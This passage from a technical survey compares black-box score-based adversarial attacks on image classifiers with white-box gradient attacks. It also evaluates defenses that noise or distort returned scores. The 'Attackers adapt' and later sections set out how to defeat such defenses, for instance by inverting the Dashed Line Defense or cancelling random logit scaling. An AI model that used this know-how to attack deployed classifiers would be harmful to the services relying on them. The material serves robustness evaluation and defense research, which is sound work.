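Adversarial training increases r, which removes much of the attacker's main advantage. It also makes the loss closer to linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a single gradient step with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 4/255. On the normal CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 38.0% after the single step and 0.2% after PGD. On the fine-tuned network, accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. They conclude that such networks are, in one sense, easier to fool, because simple attacks work about as well as complex ones.

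That is true for an attacker with gradients. But a nearly linear loss gives a score-based attacker little beyond what the linear model allows, and r/ε is close to 1 for many of the images that can still be fooled. Predictable gradients may still reduce the number of queries, but Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured the similarity of neighbouring slopes on a normally trained network, so the reduction could be different on a robust one.

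How much this matters depends on the size of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image that needs between half and all of the allowed radius, the formula gives about 770 to 3,070 queries, well within the usual budgets. MNIST images have only 784 pixel values, so an attacker could learn a linear loss completely with 785 queries. But Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per image against robust MNIST networks, so the difficulty there must come from something other than dimension, such as a loss that is far from linear. For 224-by-224 ImageNet images, the same range of r/ε gives about 38,000 to 151,000 queries. With a budget of 10,000, an attacker with no knowledge of the gradient could fool only those images that need less than about a quarter of the radius.

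## How far do score-based attacks fall short of PGD?

A white-box attacker can compute the exact gradient in one step, so it doesn't have to limit its measurements. This advantage hardly matters on an undefended network, where both kinds of attack succeed on nearly every image. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the Square Attack with 5,000 queries leaves robust accuracy about nine percentage points higher than the best gradient-based attack does. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the difference is 17 to 30 points.

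### What makes a comparison fair?

Comparing the two attacks requires the same network, images and radius. The attacks should also use the same loss, but often don't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran several versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The most successful version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with the margin loss. Score-based attacks normally use the margin loss, so comparing them with cross-entropy PGD can understate their gap to PGD by about four points.

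The number of steps and restarts matters just as much. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac et al., 2019) reports three exact-gradient attacks on one of its own robust CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Twenty steps left an accuracy of 63.7%. Taking 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points left 61.1%, and running that longer attack against every wrong class in turn left 56.3%. Any of these could appear in a paper as the network's accuracy under PGD. The query budget and the number of restarts affect the result of a score-based attack in the same way, so a paper has to state them.

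It also helps to have the robust accuracy under each attack separately. An ensemble counts an image as fooled if any of its attacks succeeds, so the combined figure doesn't show which attacks succeeded.

### Attack by attack on CIFAR-10

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, has become a standard test, and their paper lists the results of each attack. Two of the four are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

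The first version of APGD uses the cross-entropy loss and takes 100 steps. The second takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. For a target class t, it tries to raise

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the i-th highest logit. The numerator is the margin between the true class and the target. The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits, so a network can't blunt the attack by multiplying all its logits by a large number. The third member, FAB, is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth is the Square Attack, with a single run of 5,000 queries.

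The Square Attack gets at least as much computation as the gradient-based attacks in this comparison. If a gradient step counts as two passes through the network, the cross-entropy attack uses 200 passes per image and the targeted attack uses 1,800.

Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity. On some of them, the gradients are misleading and one version of APGD does far worse than the other. The first row below averages over the 16 networks where the two versions are within five points of each other and accuracy under AutoAttack stays above 30%. The other rows cover networks trained on other data or for the l2 norm.

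| Networks | Radius | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 on CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 or 0.031 | 85.4% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 56.1% |
| 2 on CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.5% | 26.8% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| 4 on CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 89.7% | 69.8% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 on ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| 1 on ImageNet | l2, 3 | 55.3% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

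On the 16 CIFAR-10 networks, the Square Attack is on average 6.3 points behind cross-entropy APGD and 8.8 points behind targeted APGD. The gap to targeted APGD is fairly stable, ranging from 6.3 to 10.3 points. The Square Attack fools about 77% as many images as targeted APGD.

Targeted APGD also succeeds on almost all the images where the Square Attack does. On each of the 16 networks, the whole ensemble lowers accuracy by at most 0.24 points more than targeted APGD alone, so the Square Attack succeeds where targeted APGD fails on at most 0.24% of the test set. On networks like these, a score-based attack adds very little to a good white-box test. On several of the 12 excluded networks, the Square Attack did better than cross-entropy APGD, and on one it beat both versions of APGD, which is a sign of gradient masking.

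Under l2, the Square Attack fools less than half as many CIFAR-10 images as targeted APGD. It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the norm and how much from the l2 version of the attack. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' design, that version can strengthen the perturbation in one window of the image only by removing it from another, because the total l2 norm is already at its limit.

### SPSA with nearly exact gradients

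Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on their network for 40 steps of 8,192 samples each, or about 330,000 samples per image. SPSA reduced accuracy to 64.9%, while PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts reduced it to 61.1%.

Most of the 3.8-point gap seems to come from PGD's restarts and extra steps, not from poor gradient estimates in SPSA. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 pixel values, so 8,192 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.85 (or about 0.76 if each sample was a single query and not a pair). PGD also took 100 times as many steps in total. The 20-step attack with exact gradients is closer to SPSA in length, and it left accuracy at 63.7%, only about a point below SPSA.

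The image-by-image comparison agrees with this. The two attacks usually ended at similar values of the margin loss, and SPSA rarely reached a lower one. But attacking each wrong class in turn beat SPSA by 8.6 points, about as much as targeted APGD beat the Square Attack. A score-based attacker could also try each class in turn, with nine times as many queries.

### ImageNet and current defenses

The gap is about twice as large on ImageNet. Under l-infinity, the Square Attack fooled 16.6% of the images and targeted APGD fooled 35.7%. Under l2, the figures were 8.7% and 27.0%.

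An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 input, but AutoAttack uses the same budget of 5,000 queries for both. In the linear model, that is more than enough to learn the whole gradient of a CIFAR-10 network. On a 224-by-224 image, it is enough to fool the network only if the image can be misclassified with a perturbation smaller than 18% of the allowed radius. If this ImageNet network's accuracy falls linearly with the radius, an attacker with no advance knowledge of the gradient would fool about 6.5% of images under l-infinity. The Square Attack fools 16.6%, presumably because its squares exploit the similar gradients at neighbouring pixels.

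Djilani and colleagues tested newer networks, including Swin-L, which then ranked first for ImageNet on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. They used 5,000 validation images and an l-infinity radius of 4/255. The first three networks in the table had standard adversarial training. The other four are much larger, and their training added extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers.

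| Network | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | Square as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 33% |

The gap narrows from 30 percentage points on the weakest network to 17 on the strongest because fewer images can be fooled by any attack on the stronger networks. Of the images that can be fooled, the Square Attack finds a smaller share on the stronger networks, so the narrower gap doesn't mean that score-based attacks are catching up.

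The table also supports Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to white-box attacks is a reasonable guide to robustness to black-box attacks. Within the best group, though, AutoAttack's success rate no longer predicts the Square Attack's, which hardly changed when the networks were made larger.

The Square Attack was still by far the strongest of the attacks without a robust substitute model. SignFlip, which uses only the predicted labels, fooled Swin-L on 1.7% of images. BASES, which combines queries with an ensemble of substitutes, fooled it on 1.3% when the substitutes were ordinary networks. Adding robust networks to the ensemble raised this to 12.6%, more than the Square Attack. An attacker who can download a robust network similar to the target may therefore do better with it than with thousands of queries.

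The paper is less useful for undefended networks. Djilani and colleagues report a 79% success rate for the Square Attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. In the text, they give this figure for a radius of 16/255 and a doubled query budget, but in the summary they place it next to a result for 4/255. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.0% on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries at a radius of 0.05, which is smaller than 16/255.

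### The exception on MNIST

On MNIST, by contrast, the score-based attack was usually stronger. Croce and Hein attacked nine robust MNIST networks at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. On eight of them, one Square Attack run of 5,000 queries left accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than either version of APGD did. On the ninth, the Square Attack and targeted APGD both reduced accuracy to zero.

One of these networks is proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy under any attack at this radius. The score-based Square Attack lowered accuracy to 93.97%, which is at most 0.65 points above the true worst case. Targeted APGD, which uses gradients, lowered it only to 94.88%, at least 0.9 points above the worst case.

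In a longer test, with 50 restarts and up to a million queries per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 88.25% on Mądry and colleagues' network, slightly short of the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the best white-box result of 93.33%. Researchers had attacked both networks for years with no limit on computation, so the white-box figures reflected careful effort.

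On images this small, 5,000 queries are plenty to learn a linear loss. This explains why the score-based attack matches PGD but not why it outperforms it, since PGD has the same information at every step. It probably does better because gradients on these networks often point towards poor local optima, and the Square Attack's large random changes can jump past them.

### How much larger are the perturbations?

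An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that works instead of fixing the radius. This gives a finer comparison, because two attacks that both fool the model on every image may still need perturbations of different sizes.

Chen and colleagues designed ZOO as a score-based copy of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Both minimize

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert^2 + c \cdot \max\{L(x'),\, 0\}$$

where L is the margin loss and c sets how much a misclassification is worth relative to a small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compute L from the logits, while ZOO uses log-probabilities. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both attacks tried up to nine values of c for each image. The white-box attack succeeded on every image in all five experiments.

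| Data and goal | Mean l2 size, white-box | Mean l2 size, ZOO | Ratio | ZOO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.481 | 1.496 | 1.01 | 100% |
| MNIST, targeted | 2.007 | 1.987 | 0.99 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.180 | 0.200 | 1.11 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.380 | 0.399 | 1.05 | 96.8% |
| ImageNet (Inception v3), untargeted | 0.373 | 1.199 | 3.21 | 88.9% |

ZOO's mean perturbation size leaves out the 1.1% of attacks that failed, and those images probably needed large changes. The ratio of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that ZOO found better perturbations.

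In the linear model, an attacker who has measured k directions needs a perturbation √(d/k) times as long as the white-box attacker's. On Inception v3, the factor is 5.2 after 10,000 directions. Once k reaches d, the factor is 1 and further measurements don't help.

ZOO measured far more than d slopes on the small images. Each iteration measures 128 slopes with two queries each. The limit per value of c was 3,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, enough to measure each pixel value's slope about 490 times on MNIST and 42 times on CIFAR-10. The model therefore predicts no gap on either dataset, which is correct for MNIST and slightly wrong for CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% to 11% gap on CIFAR-10 must come from the optimization itself. When Chen and colleagues replaced Adam with a version of Newton's method and kept the same number of iterations, the untargeted CIFAR-10 perturbations were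 31% larger than the white-box ones.

On Inception v3, ZOO stopped after estimating 192,000 slopes in 1,500 iterations. The formula gives a factor of 1.2, but the measured factor was 3.2. One reason is that ZOO optimized a 32-by-32 colour image and enlarged it to full size, so it searched 3,072 dimensions instead of 268,203. That makes the search feasible but excludes part of the gradient, however many queries the attacker makes. In Guo and colleagues' white-box test, limiting the attack to 2,352 low-frequency dimensions made the perturbations about 1.6 times as long, which suggests the size of this effect.

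ZOO also kept c fixed at 10 on ImageNet, because trying several values would have taken too much computation. Its 1,500 iterations may not have been enough to shrink the perturbation after the first success. The true ratio is probably above 3.2, because the average leaves out the 11% of images on which ZOO failed.

### Accuracy against radius and against queries

Comparing two attacks or two networks at a single radius can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the radius. If an attack works at a fixed radius, they suggest using binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeds on each image. The curve should eventually reach zero accuracy, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also treats this curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness.

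In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew such curves for 15 attacks and 16 networks, along with curves of accuracy against the number of queries. They found that the ranking of networks can change along the curves. Under white-box attacks, for example, a TRADES network was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

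The white-box baseline was BIM with 20 steps. BIM is PGD without the random start. The score-based attacks could use up to 20,000 queries. NES and SPSA each used 100 directions per step. NATTACK, a method by Li and colleagues, adjusts the centre of a Gaussian distribution until images drawn from it are likely to be misclassified, rather than estimating a gradient for PGD. The table gives the median smallest l-infinity radius at which each attack succeeded, followed by the accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031).

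| Attack | Undefended ResNet-56 | Mądry and colleagues' network | TRADES network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (white-box) | 0.002 / 0.0% | 0.030 / 48.3% | 0.037 / 56.8% |
| NATTACK | 0.002 / 0.0% | 0.030 / 48.6% | 0.037 / 55.8% |
| SPSA | 0.003 / 0.0% | 0.042 / 61.1% | 0.049 / 64.9% |
| NES | 0.004 / 0.0% | 0.048 / 65.5% | 0.055 / 66.7% |

NATTACK matches the white-box attack, BIM, on all three networks, but BIM is a weak baseline here because it had no restarts and used the cross-entropy loss, while NES and SPSA used the margin loss. Croce and Hein ran targeted APGD on apparently the same two robust networks, at nearly the same radius, and reached 44.3% and 53.1%. NATTACK is about 4 and 3 points behind those results.

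NES and SPSA are much further behind, although 20,000 queries cover 10,000 directions, over three times the number of pixel values. This may be because sign steps discard information. With 100 directions per step, the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the gradient. If the slopes are normally distributed, the estimated sign is right only about 57% of the time for a typical pixel value. Each step moves the value by 0.15ε, and the projection stops it at the edge of the allowed range. Once a value reaches the correct edge, more correct steps have no effect, but any wrong step moves it back.

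By a rough calculation for a linear loss, the perturbation after 100 such steps is about 60% as effective as a perfect one, so NES should need a radius about 1.6 times as large as the white-box attack does. This agrees with the measured medians on Mądry and colleagues' network, 0.048 for NES and 0.030 for the white-box attack. SPSA did somewhat better than this estimate, with a ratio of 1.4.

One defense in the benchmark, which adds random noise inside the network, shows a far larger gap. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 23.5% under BIM but about 79% under NES and SPSA. The noise swamps the small score differences that these two attacks depend on. NATTACK, which takes much larger samples around the image, lowered the accuracy to 48.6%.

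### Why is the gap small on undefended networks?

The gap isn't always small in relative terms. On the undefended ResNet-56, NES needs perturbations about twice as large as the white-box attack's, a larger ratio than on either robust network. But the NES perturbations, at 0.004, are only an eighth of the allowed radius, so both attacks succeed on every image.

The gap in perturbation size and the gap in robust accuracy are connected. Suppose a score-based attack needs perturbations q times as large as the white-box attack's, and let r be the smallest perturbation size at which the white-box attack succeeds on a given image. At radius ε, the white-box attack succeeds on images with r up to ε, and the score-based attack succeeds on those with r up to ε/q. The difference in robust accuracy is therefore the share of images with r between ε/q and ε.

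On an undefended network, hardly any images are in that range. In ZOO's white-box comparison, the average l2 perturbation on Inception v3 was 0.37. At the usual radius of 5, a score-based attack could therefore need a perturbation 13 times as large on a typical image and still succeed. In the linear model, about 1,500 directions are enough for this. The estimate depends heavily on the experiment, since Guo and colleagues' average for the same kind of white-box attack on ImageNet was 2.05, which would allow only a factor of 2.4. With 10,000 queries on Inception v3, the Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images under l-infinity, so a white-box attack could succeed on at most another 0.3%. Under l2 it failed on 7.1%, so a noticeable gap is possible there even without a defense.

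Adversarial training moves many images into the critical range. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the median r is about 0.030, almost exactly the standard radius. SPSA's perturbations then need to be only 1.4 times as large as the white-box ones to produce a gap of 13 points.

### What does a larger budget buy?

Both gaps shrink as the number of queries grows. In the linear model, the size ratio √(d/k) halves with every fourfold increase in k and reaches 1 when k = d. The gap in success rate disappears long before then on a network whose images mostly have small r, but it can persist on a robust network until the size ratio is close to 1.

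Chen and colleagues found that ZOO couldn't make Inception v3 classify a picture of a bagel as anything else when it searched 3,072 dimensions for 1,500 iterations. With more queries and a search space that grew to 49,152 dimensions during the attack, ZOO achieved the harder goal of making the network classify the bagel as a grand piano. This took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. When the search space stayed a fixed size, ZOO didn't succeed within 20,000 iterations.

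On small images, a few thousand queries already exceed the input dimension d, and using more lowers accuracy only slightly. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a single 5,000-query run of the Square Attack left accuracy at 88.56%, and a million queries per image lowered it only to 88.25%. On CIFAR-10, the choice of method matters more than the number of queries. The Square Attack left accuracy at 53.1% on Mądry and colleagues' network with 5,000 queries, while SPSA left it at 61.1% with 20,000.

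A bigger query budget should help most on large images. Under the linear model, raising the budget from 5,000 to 50,000 queries on a robust 224-by-224 ImageNet network would let the attack succeed on images that need up to 58% of the radius, compared with 18% at the smaller budget.

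## What happens when the returned scores are noisy or deliberately altered?

All the query counts so far assume that the service returns exact scores. If the service adds randomness or deliberately changes the scores, score-based attacks become much less effective. But most of the adversarial examples still exist, so an attacker with access to gradients loses little or nothing.

### The price of noise

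Suppose every returned loss contains fresh random noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who compares two images a distance μ apart sees a difference of about μs, where s is the slope in that direction, plus noise of size √2σ. If the noise is larger than the difference, the attacker has to average many measurements. Averaging n of them reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so the cost grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. In the linear model, the number of directions becomes

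$$k \approx d\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2 s^2}\right)$$

Take an Inception v3 image that needs a twentieth of the allowed radius, for which 670 directions are enough when replies are exact. If the gradient has length 1, a typical random direction has a slope of 0.0019, and a probe of length 0.05 changes the loss by about 0.0001. Noise of 0.001, enough to turn a score of 0.850 into 0.851, multiplies the number of directions by about 215, to 145,000. At two queries each, that is 290,000 queries. (The worst-case bounds also rise under fresh noise, from about d to d².)

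A longer probe reduces the number of extra queries, which is inversely proportional to μ². At μ = 0.5 the multiplier would be only about 3. But the loss is not linear over that distance. With a smoothness constant of 1, the worst-case error from curvature is 0.25, more than 100 times the slope the attacker wants to measure.

Noise affects random search even though it doesn't measure slopes, because it must still decide whether each change lowered the loss. If a change truly lowers the loss by σ, noise in the two readings makes the attacker reject it 24% of the time. If it lowers the loss by a tenth of σ, the attacker rejects it almost half the time. The Square Attack also never queries its current image again, so if a bad change happens to get a very low reading, the attack keeps it and then rejects later images that are actually better.

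### Random noise in the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to every pixel value before the image reaches the network. To first order, this shifts the loss by the size of the noise times the gradient's length. A Gaussian probe shifts the loss by the probe's size per pixel value times the same length, so only the ratio ρ of noise size to probe size matters. The formula above then gives a multiplier of 1 + 2ρ². Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows almost identically, as (1 + √2ρ)². With noise of 0.02 and a probe of 0.001, the multipliers are 801 and 857. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that an upper bound can't show that a defense works, since attacks may need far fewer queries than the bound allows.

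*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even small input noise neutralizes most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues think such results overestimate how well small noise defends, because the attacker can lengthen the probe. When noise and probe were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. But attacks soon get worse as the probe lengthens. On ImageNet, lengthening it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate from about 5% to 23% for NES and 26% for Bandits.

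For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues therefore tuned each attack's probe size and let it average up to ten replies per image. The table gives failure rates for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | NES | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
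| With noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images, noise of 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 14.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained, noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 63.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone does little against the strongest attack, which still fools the network on about 90% of images. Noise helps more when the network is already robust, presumably because the attacker then has to follow the loss for longer.

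Averaging repeated replies helps some attacks but not others. In a test on ImageNet with fixed probe sizes and a fixed budget, querying every image ten times cut the Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17% but raised that of NES from 76% to 78%. The linear model predicts this difference. In a gradient estimate, querying a new direction averages out noise as well as a repeat does and also adds information, so repeating a query is never better. Repeats are useful in random search because it has to get individual decisions right.

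### Changing the scores but not the label

Input noise changes some predictions, which is why it costs accuracy. Four newer defenses keep the predicted class and change only the scores.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense, AAA, that reshapes the margin to mislead the attacker's search. AAA divides the range of possible logit margins into intervals of width 6 and reverses the slope inside each. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the returned margin rises from 0 to 6, so an attacker who tries to lower the returned margin moves away from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, the Square Attack reduced an undefended WideResNet-28's accuracy to 0.09%. Accuracy under the same attack was 80.6% with AAA, compared with 67.4% for an adversarially trained network. With AAA, accuracy was between 77% and 86%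 under SignHunter, SimBA, NES and Bandits. On ImageNet at 4/255, AAA raised a WideResNet-50's accuracy under the Square Attack from 9.3% to 62.5%. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the reversed lines with a smooth wave.

The Dashed Line Defense uses the same intervals but makes the returned margin jump between two branches. If the true margin is t above the bottom of its interval, the returned margin is t′ above it, where

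$$t' = 1.8 + 0.7\,t \quad\text{or}\quad t' = 1.8 - 0.3\,t$$

The branch changes every 0.12 units of t. A better image gets a lower returned margin on the upper branch but a higher one on the lower branch, so an attacker who lands on the lower branch is trapped. According to a theorem in the paper, if the true margin starts at 6 or more and no step changes it by more than 0.5, a standard attack on a randomized version of the defense succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, the Square Attack succeeded on 28% of ImageNet images against a WideResNet-50, presumably because it takes larger steps.

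*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, a perturbation radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, success rates against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 100% to 49% for the Square Attack, from 99% to 57% for NES, from nearly 100% to 28% for Bandits, from 100% to 21% for SignHunter and from 79% to 48% for ZO-signSGD. The Square Attack's mean number of queries also fell, from 74 to 14, because it still fooled the easy images almost at once but then stopped making progress on the rest.

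These factors make the returned probabilities nearly useless to honest users. On a CIFAR-10 network, they raised the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 2.7% to 4.5%. The network's ordinary error rate is also 4.5%, so it would have the same calibration error if it reported 100% confidence in every prediction.

Javeri and colleagues deliberately bias the scores instead of randomizing them. For each query, their Gradient Confusion Defense computes the gradients of the logits with respect to every pixel, then searches for nearby probabilities whose implied loss gradient points as far from the true one as possible. This adds about 15% to the running time. With a budget of only 1,000 queries at a radius of 0.05, the defense cut the Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 98% to 34% on an ImageNet vision transformer.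 On the ResNet-18, SignHunter's success rate fell from 99% to 15% and that of Bandits from 98% to 28%. AAA did better against the Square Attack on the transformer, holding it to 27%. The Gradient Confusion Defense also distorts the scores the most. On ImageNet, its absolute changes to the probabilities total 0.58 per image on average, about twice AAA's.

### The adversarial examples remain

A defense that alters the scores without changing any predicted label leaves every adversarial example in place. Without AAA, the Square Attack found an adversarial example for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, and those examples still fool the network when AAA is switched on. The defended network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 0.1%, although it measures 80.6% under the Square Attack. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the original logits. Both kinds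 of attack succeed on almost every image without AAA, so the defense opens a gap of about 80 percentage points between them without making the network more robust.

Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness and warn that it would misleadingly raise a network's accuracy under AutoAttack. They aim to stop attackers who see only scores, whom they consider the practical threat. Noise can similarly widen the gap between a network's robustness to score-based attacks and its robustness to white-box attacks, as it did for the network with internal noise in Dong, Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

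These defenses don't affect label-only attacks either, and sometimes an attacker does better by ignoring the scores. At an l2 radius of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, the Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced the AAA-defended network's accuracy to 63%. With the same number of queries, the label-only attack RamBo reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 10%, and it should do about as well against AAA because the labels are the same. At a radius of 1.5, however, RamBo only reduced accuracy to 94%, while the Square Attack without AAA reduced it to 0.3%. Altering the scores can therefore make an attack at most as hard as a label-only attack, which at small radii is still much harder than a score-based attack on an undefended network.

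### Attackers adapt

An attacker who suspects AAA can try raising the returned loss. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' own 100-query test, this cut the original version's accuracy from 81% to 57%, while AAA-sine kept 76%. They argue that a real attacker doesn't know which defense a service uses and would need queries and effort to find out.

But an attacker can beat AAA-sine without knowing its details, by switching between lowering and raising the loss whenever progress stops. Two groups published this tactic in 2026. In *Random Logit Scaling*, it raised the Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%, with an average of 2,946 queries. *Dashed Line Defense* tested it on ImageNet along with two tactics that sometimes accept worse images, one at a fixed rate and the other at a falling rate (simulated annealing). The table gives a WideResNet-50's accuracy after 2,500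 queries at a radius of 0.05, on images it classified correctly before the attack.

| Square Attack tactic | No defense | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA, original | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept some worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
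| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Annealing leaves the defended network with 60.9% accuracy, which the paper treats as the defense's worst case. It leaves the undefended network with 58.1%, so it is a weak attack even without the defense, and the result is little evidence of how well the defense works.

A fully informed attacker can undo the Dashed Line Defense and recover the true margin, t, after every query. The upper branch returns only values of t′ above 1.8 and the lower branch only values below it, so attackers can tell which branch a reply came from, contrary to what the paper argues. If t is 4, the defense returns either 4.6 or 0.6, and anyone who knows the two formulas can work back from either number to 4.

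Random Logit Scaling has a similar weakness. The random factor multiplies every difference between logits equally, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another, such as the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This ratio contains no randomness and is still negative exactly when the image is misclassified. The paper assumes that attackers see the scaled logits, so they could use this attack, but its adaptive tests only average repeated replies.

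On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the Square Attack's success rate against Random Logit Scaling only from 44.5% to 46.2%, which the paper takes as a sign of robustness. But in another of its tests, averaging 25 replies per image brought the success rate to 76%, and to 97% against input noise of 0.01. The plateau therefore seems to occur because the attack gets stuck on misleading scores. The paper concedes that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argues that they make the attack more expensive and easier to detect.

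Javeri and colleagues respond that averaging removes random variation but not a systematic bias. This is correct, and because their defense gives identical replies to a repeated query, averaging them gains nothing. The measured bias is moderate, though. On ten ImageNet images, many of the angles between the exposed and true gradients were near 50 degrees. A step along a gradient 50 degrees off still lowers the true loss 64% as fast as the best step. In the linear model, this multiplies the number of queries by only 2.4. For random search with small Gaussian steps, a theorem in the paper implies that at least 28% of decisions are wrong at that angle. On CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was only 25 to 28 degrees for most of the attack, so the large fall in success rates probably has other causes too, such as jumps in the scores between neighbouring images.

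The adaptive tests don't establish how strong the defense is. Neither averaging nor switching directions was designed for this defense, and both made the Square Attack less successful on the vision transformer. It succeeded on 34% of images without adaptation, 30% with switching directions, and 24% with averaging.

### Rounded scores and partial replies

A service can also withhold information by rounding its scores. If it rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the probe in the example above, which changes the loss by 0.0001, almost always gets the same reply as the original image. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the rounding is the same every time. A random probe would need a length of about 5 to change the margin by 0.01, and that is the entire usual l2 radius on ImageNet. Rounding should hinder the Square Attack less, because its changes are large and the effects of neighbouring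 pixels tend to add up. If the top score rounds to 1.00, though, any attack starts with no information about which changes help.

Returning only the top few classes offers little protection against untargeted attacks. The margin loss uses just two scores, and an attacker who sees only one can try to lower it. In a targeted attack, the target class is usually missing from the reply at first. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues solved this by starting from an image of the target class and moving it gradually towards the original, while keeping the target among the returned classes. With only the top class and its score, they needed about four times as many queries as with all the scores.

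Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, adapted the Square Attack to services that return only the top few scores. Their version beat earlier attacks for that setting but did worse than attacks that use only the label. An attacker who sees the top scores also sees the label and could run the label-only attack instead, so this result reflects how little research has gone into attacks that use the top scores, not any protection from hiding the other scores.

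## How do score-based attacks reveal that white-box results are too good?

Some defenses spoil a network's gradients but leave its scores informative. PGD then finds few adversarial examples, so the network looks robust. A score-based attack can still find the examples that PGD missed.

A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a score-based attack instead, so PGD should never do clearly worse than a score-based attack. Suppose PGD leaves a network with 88% accuracy and the Square Attack leaves it with 1%, on the same images and at the same radius. PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 87% of the images. The lower figure is more reliable because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and an attack can fail even when one does.

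Uesato et al. (2018) call the difference between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured by a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can compute the true risk of a large network, but if a stronger attack measures a higher risk, the difference between the two measurements is a lower bound on the obscurity. A score-based attack that does worse than PGD doesn't show that the model's obscurity to PGD is low, because both attacks may still be missing most of the adversarial examples.

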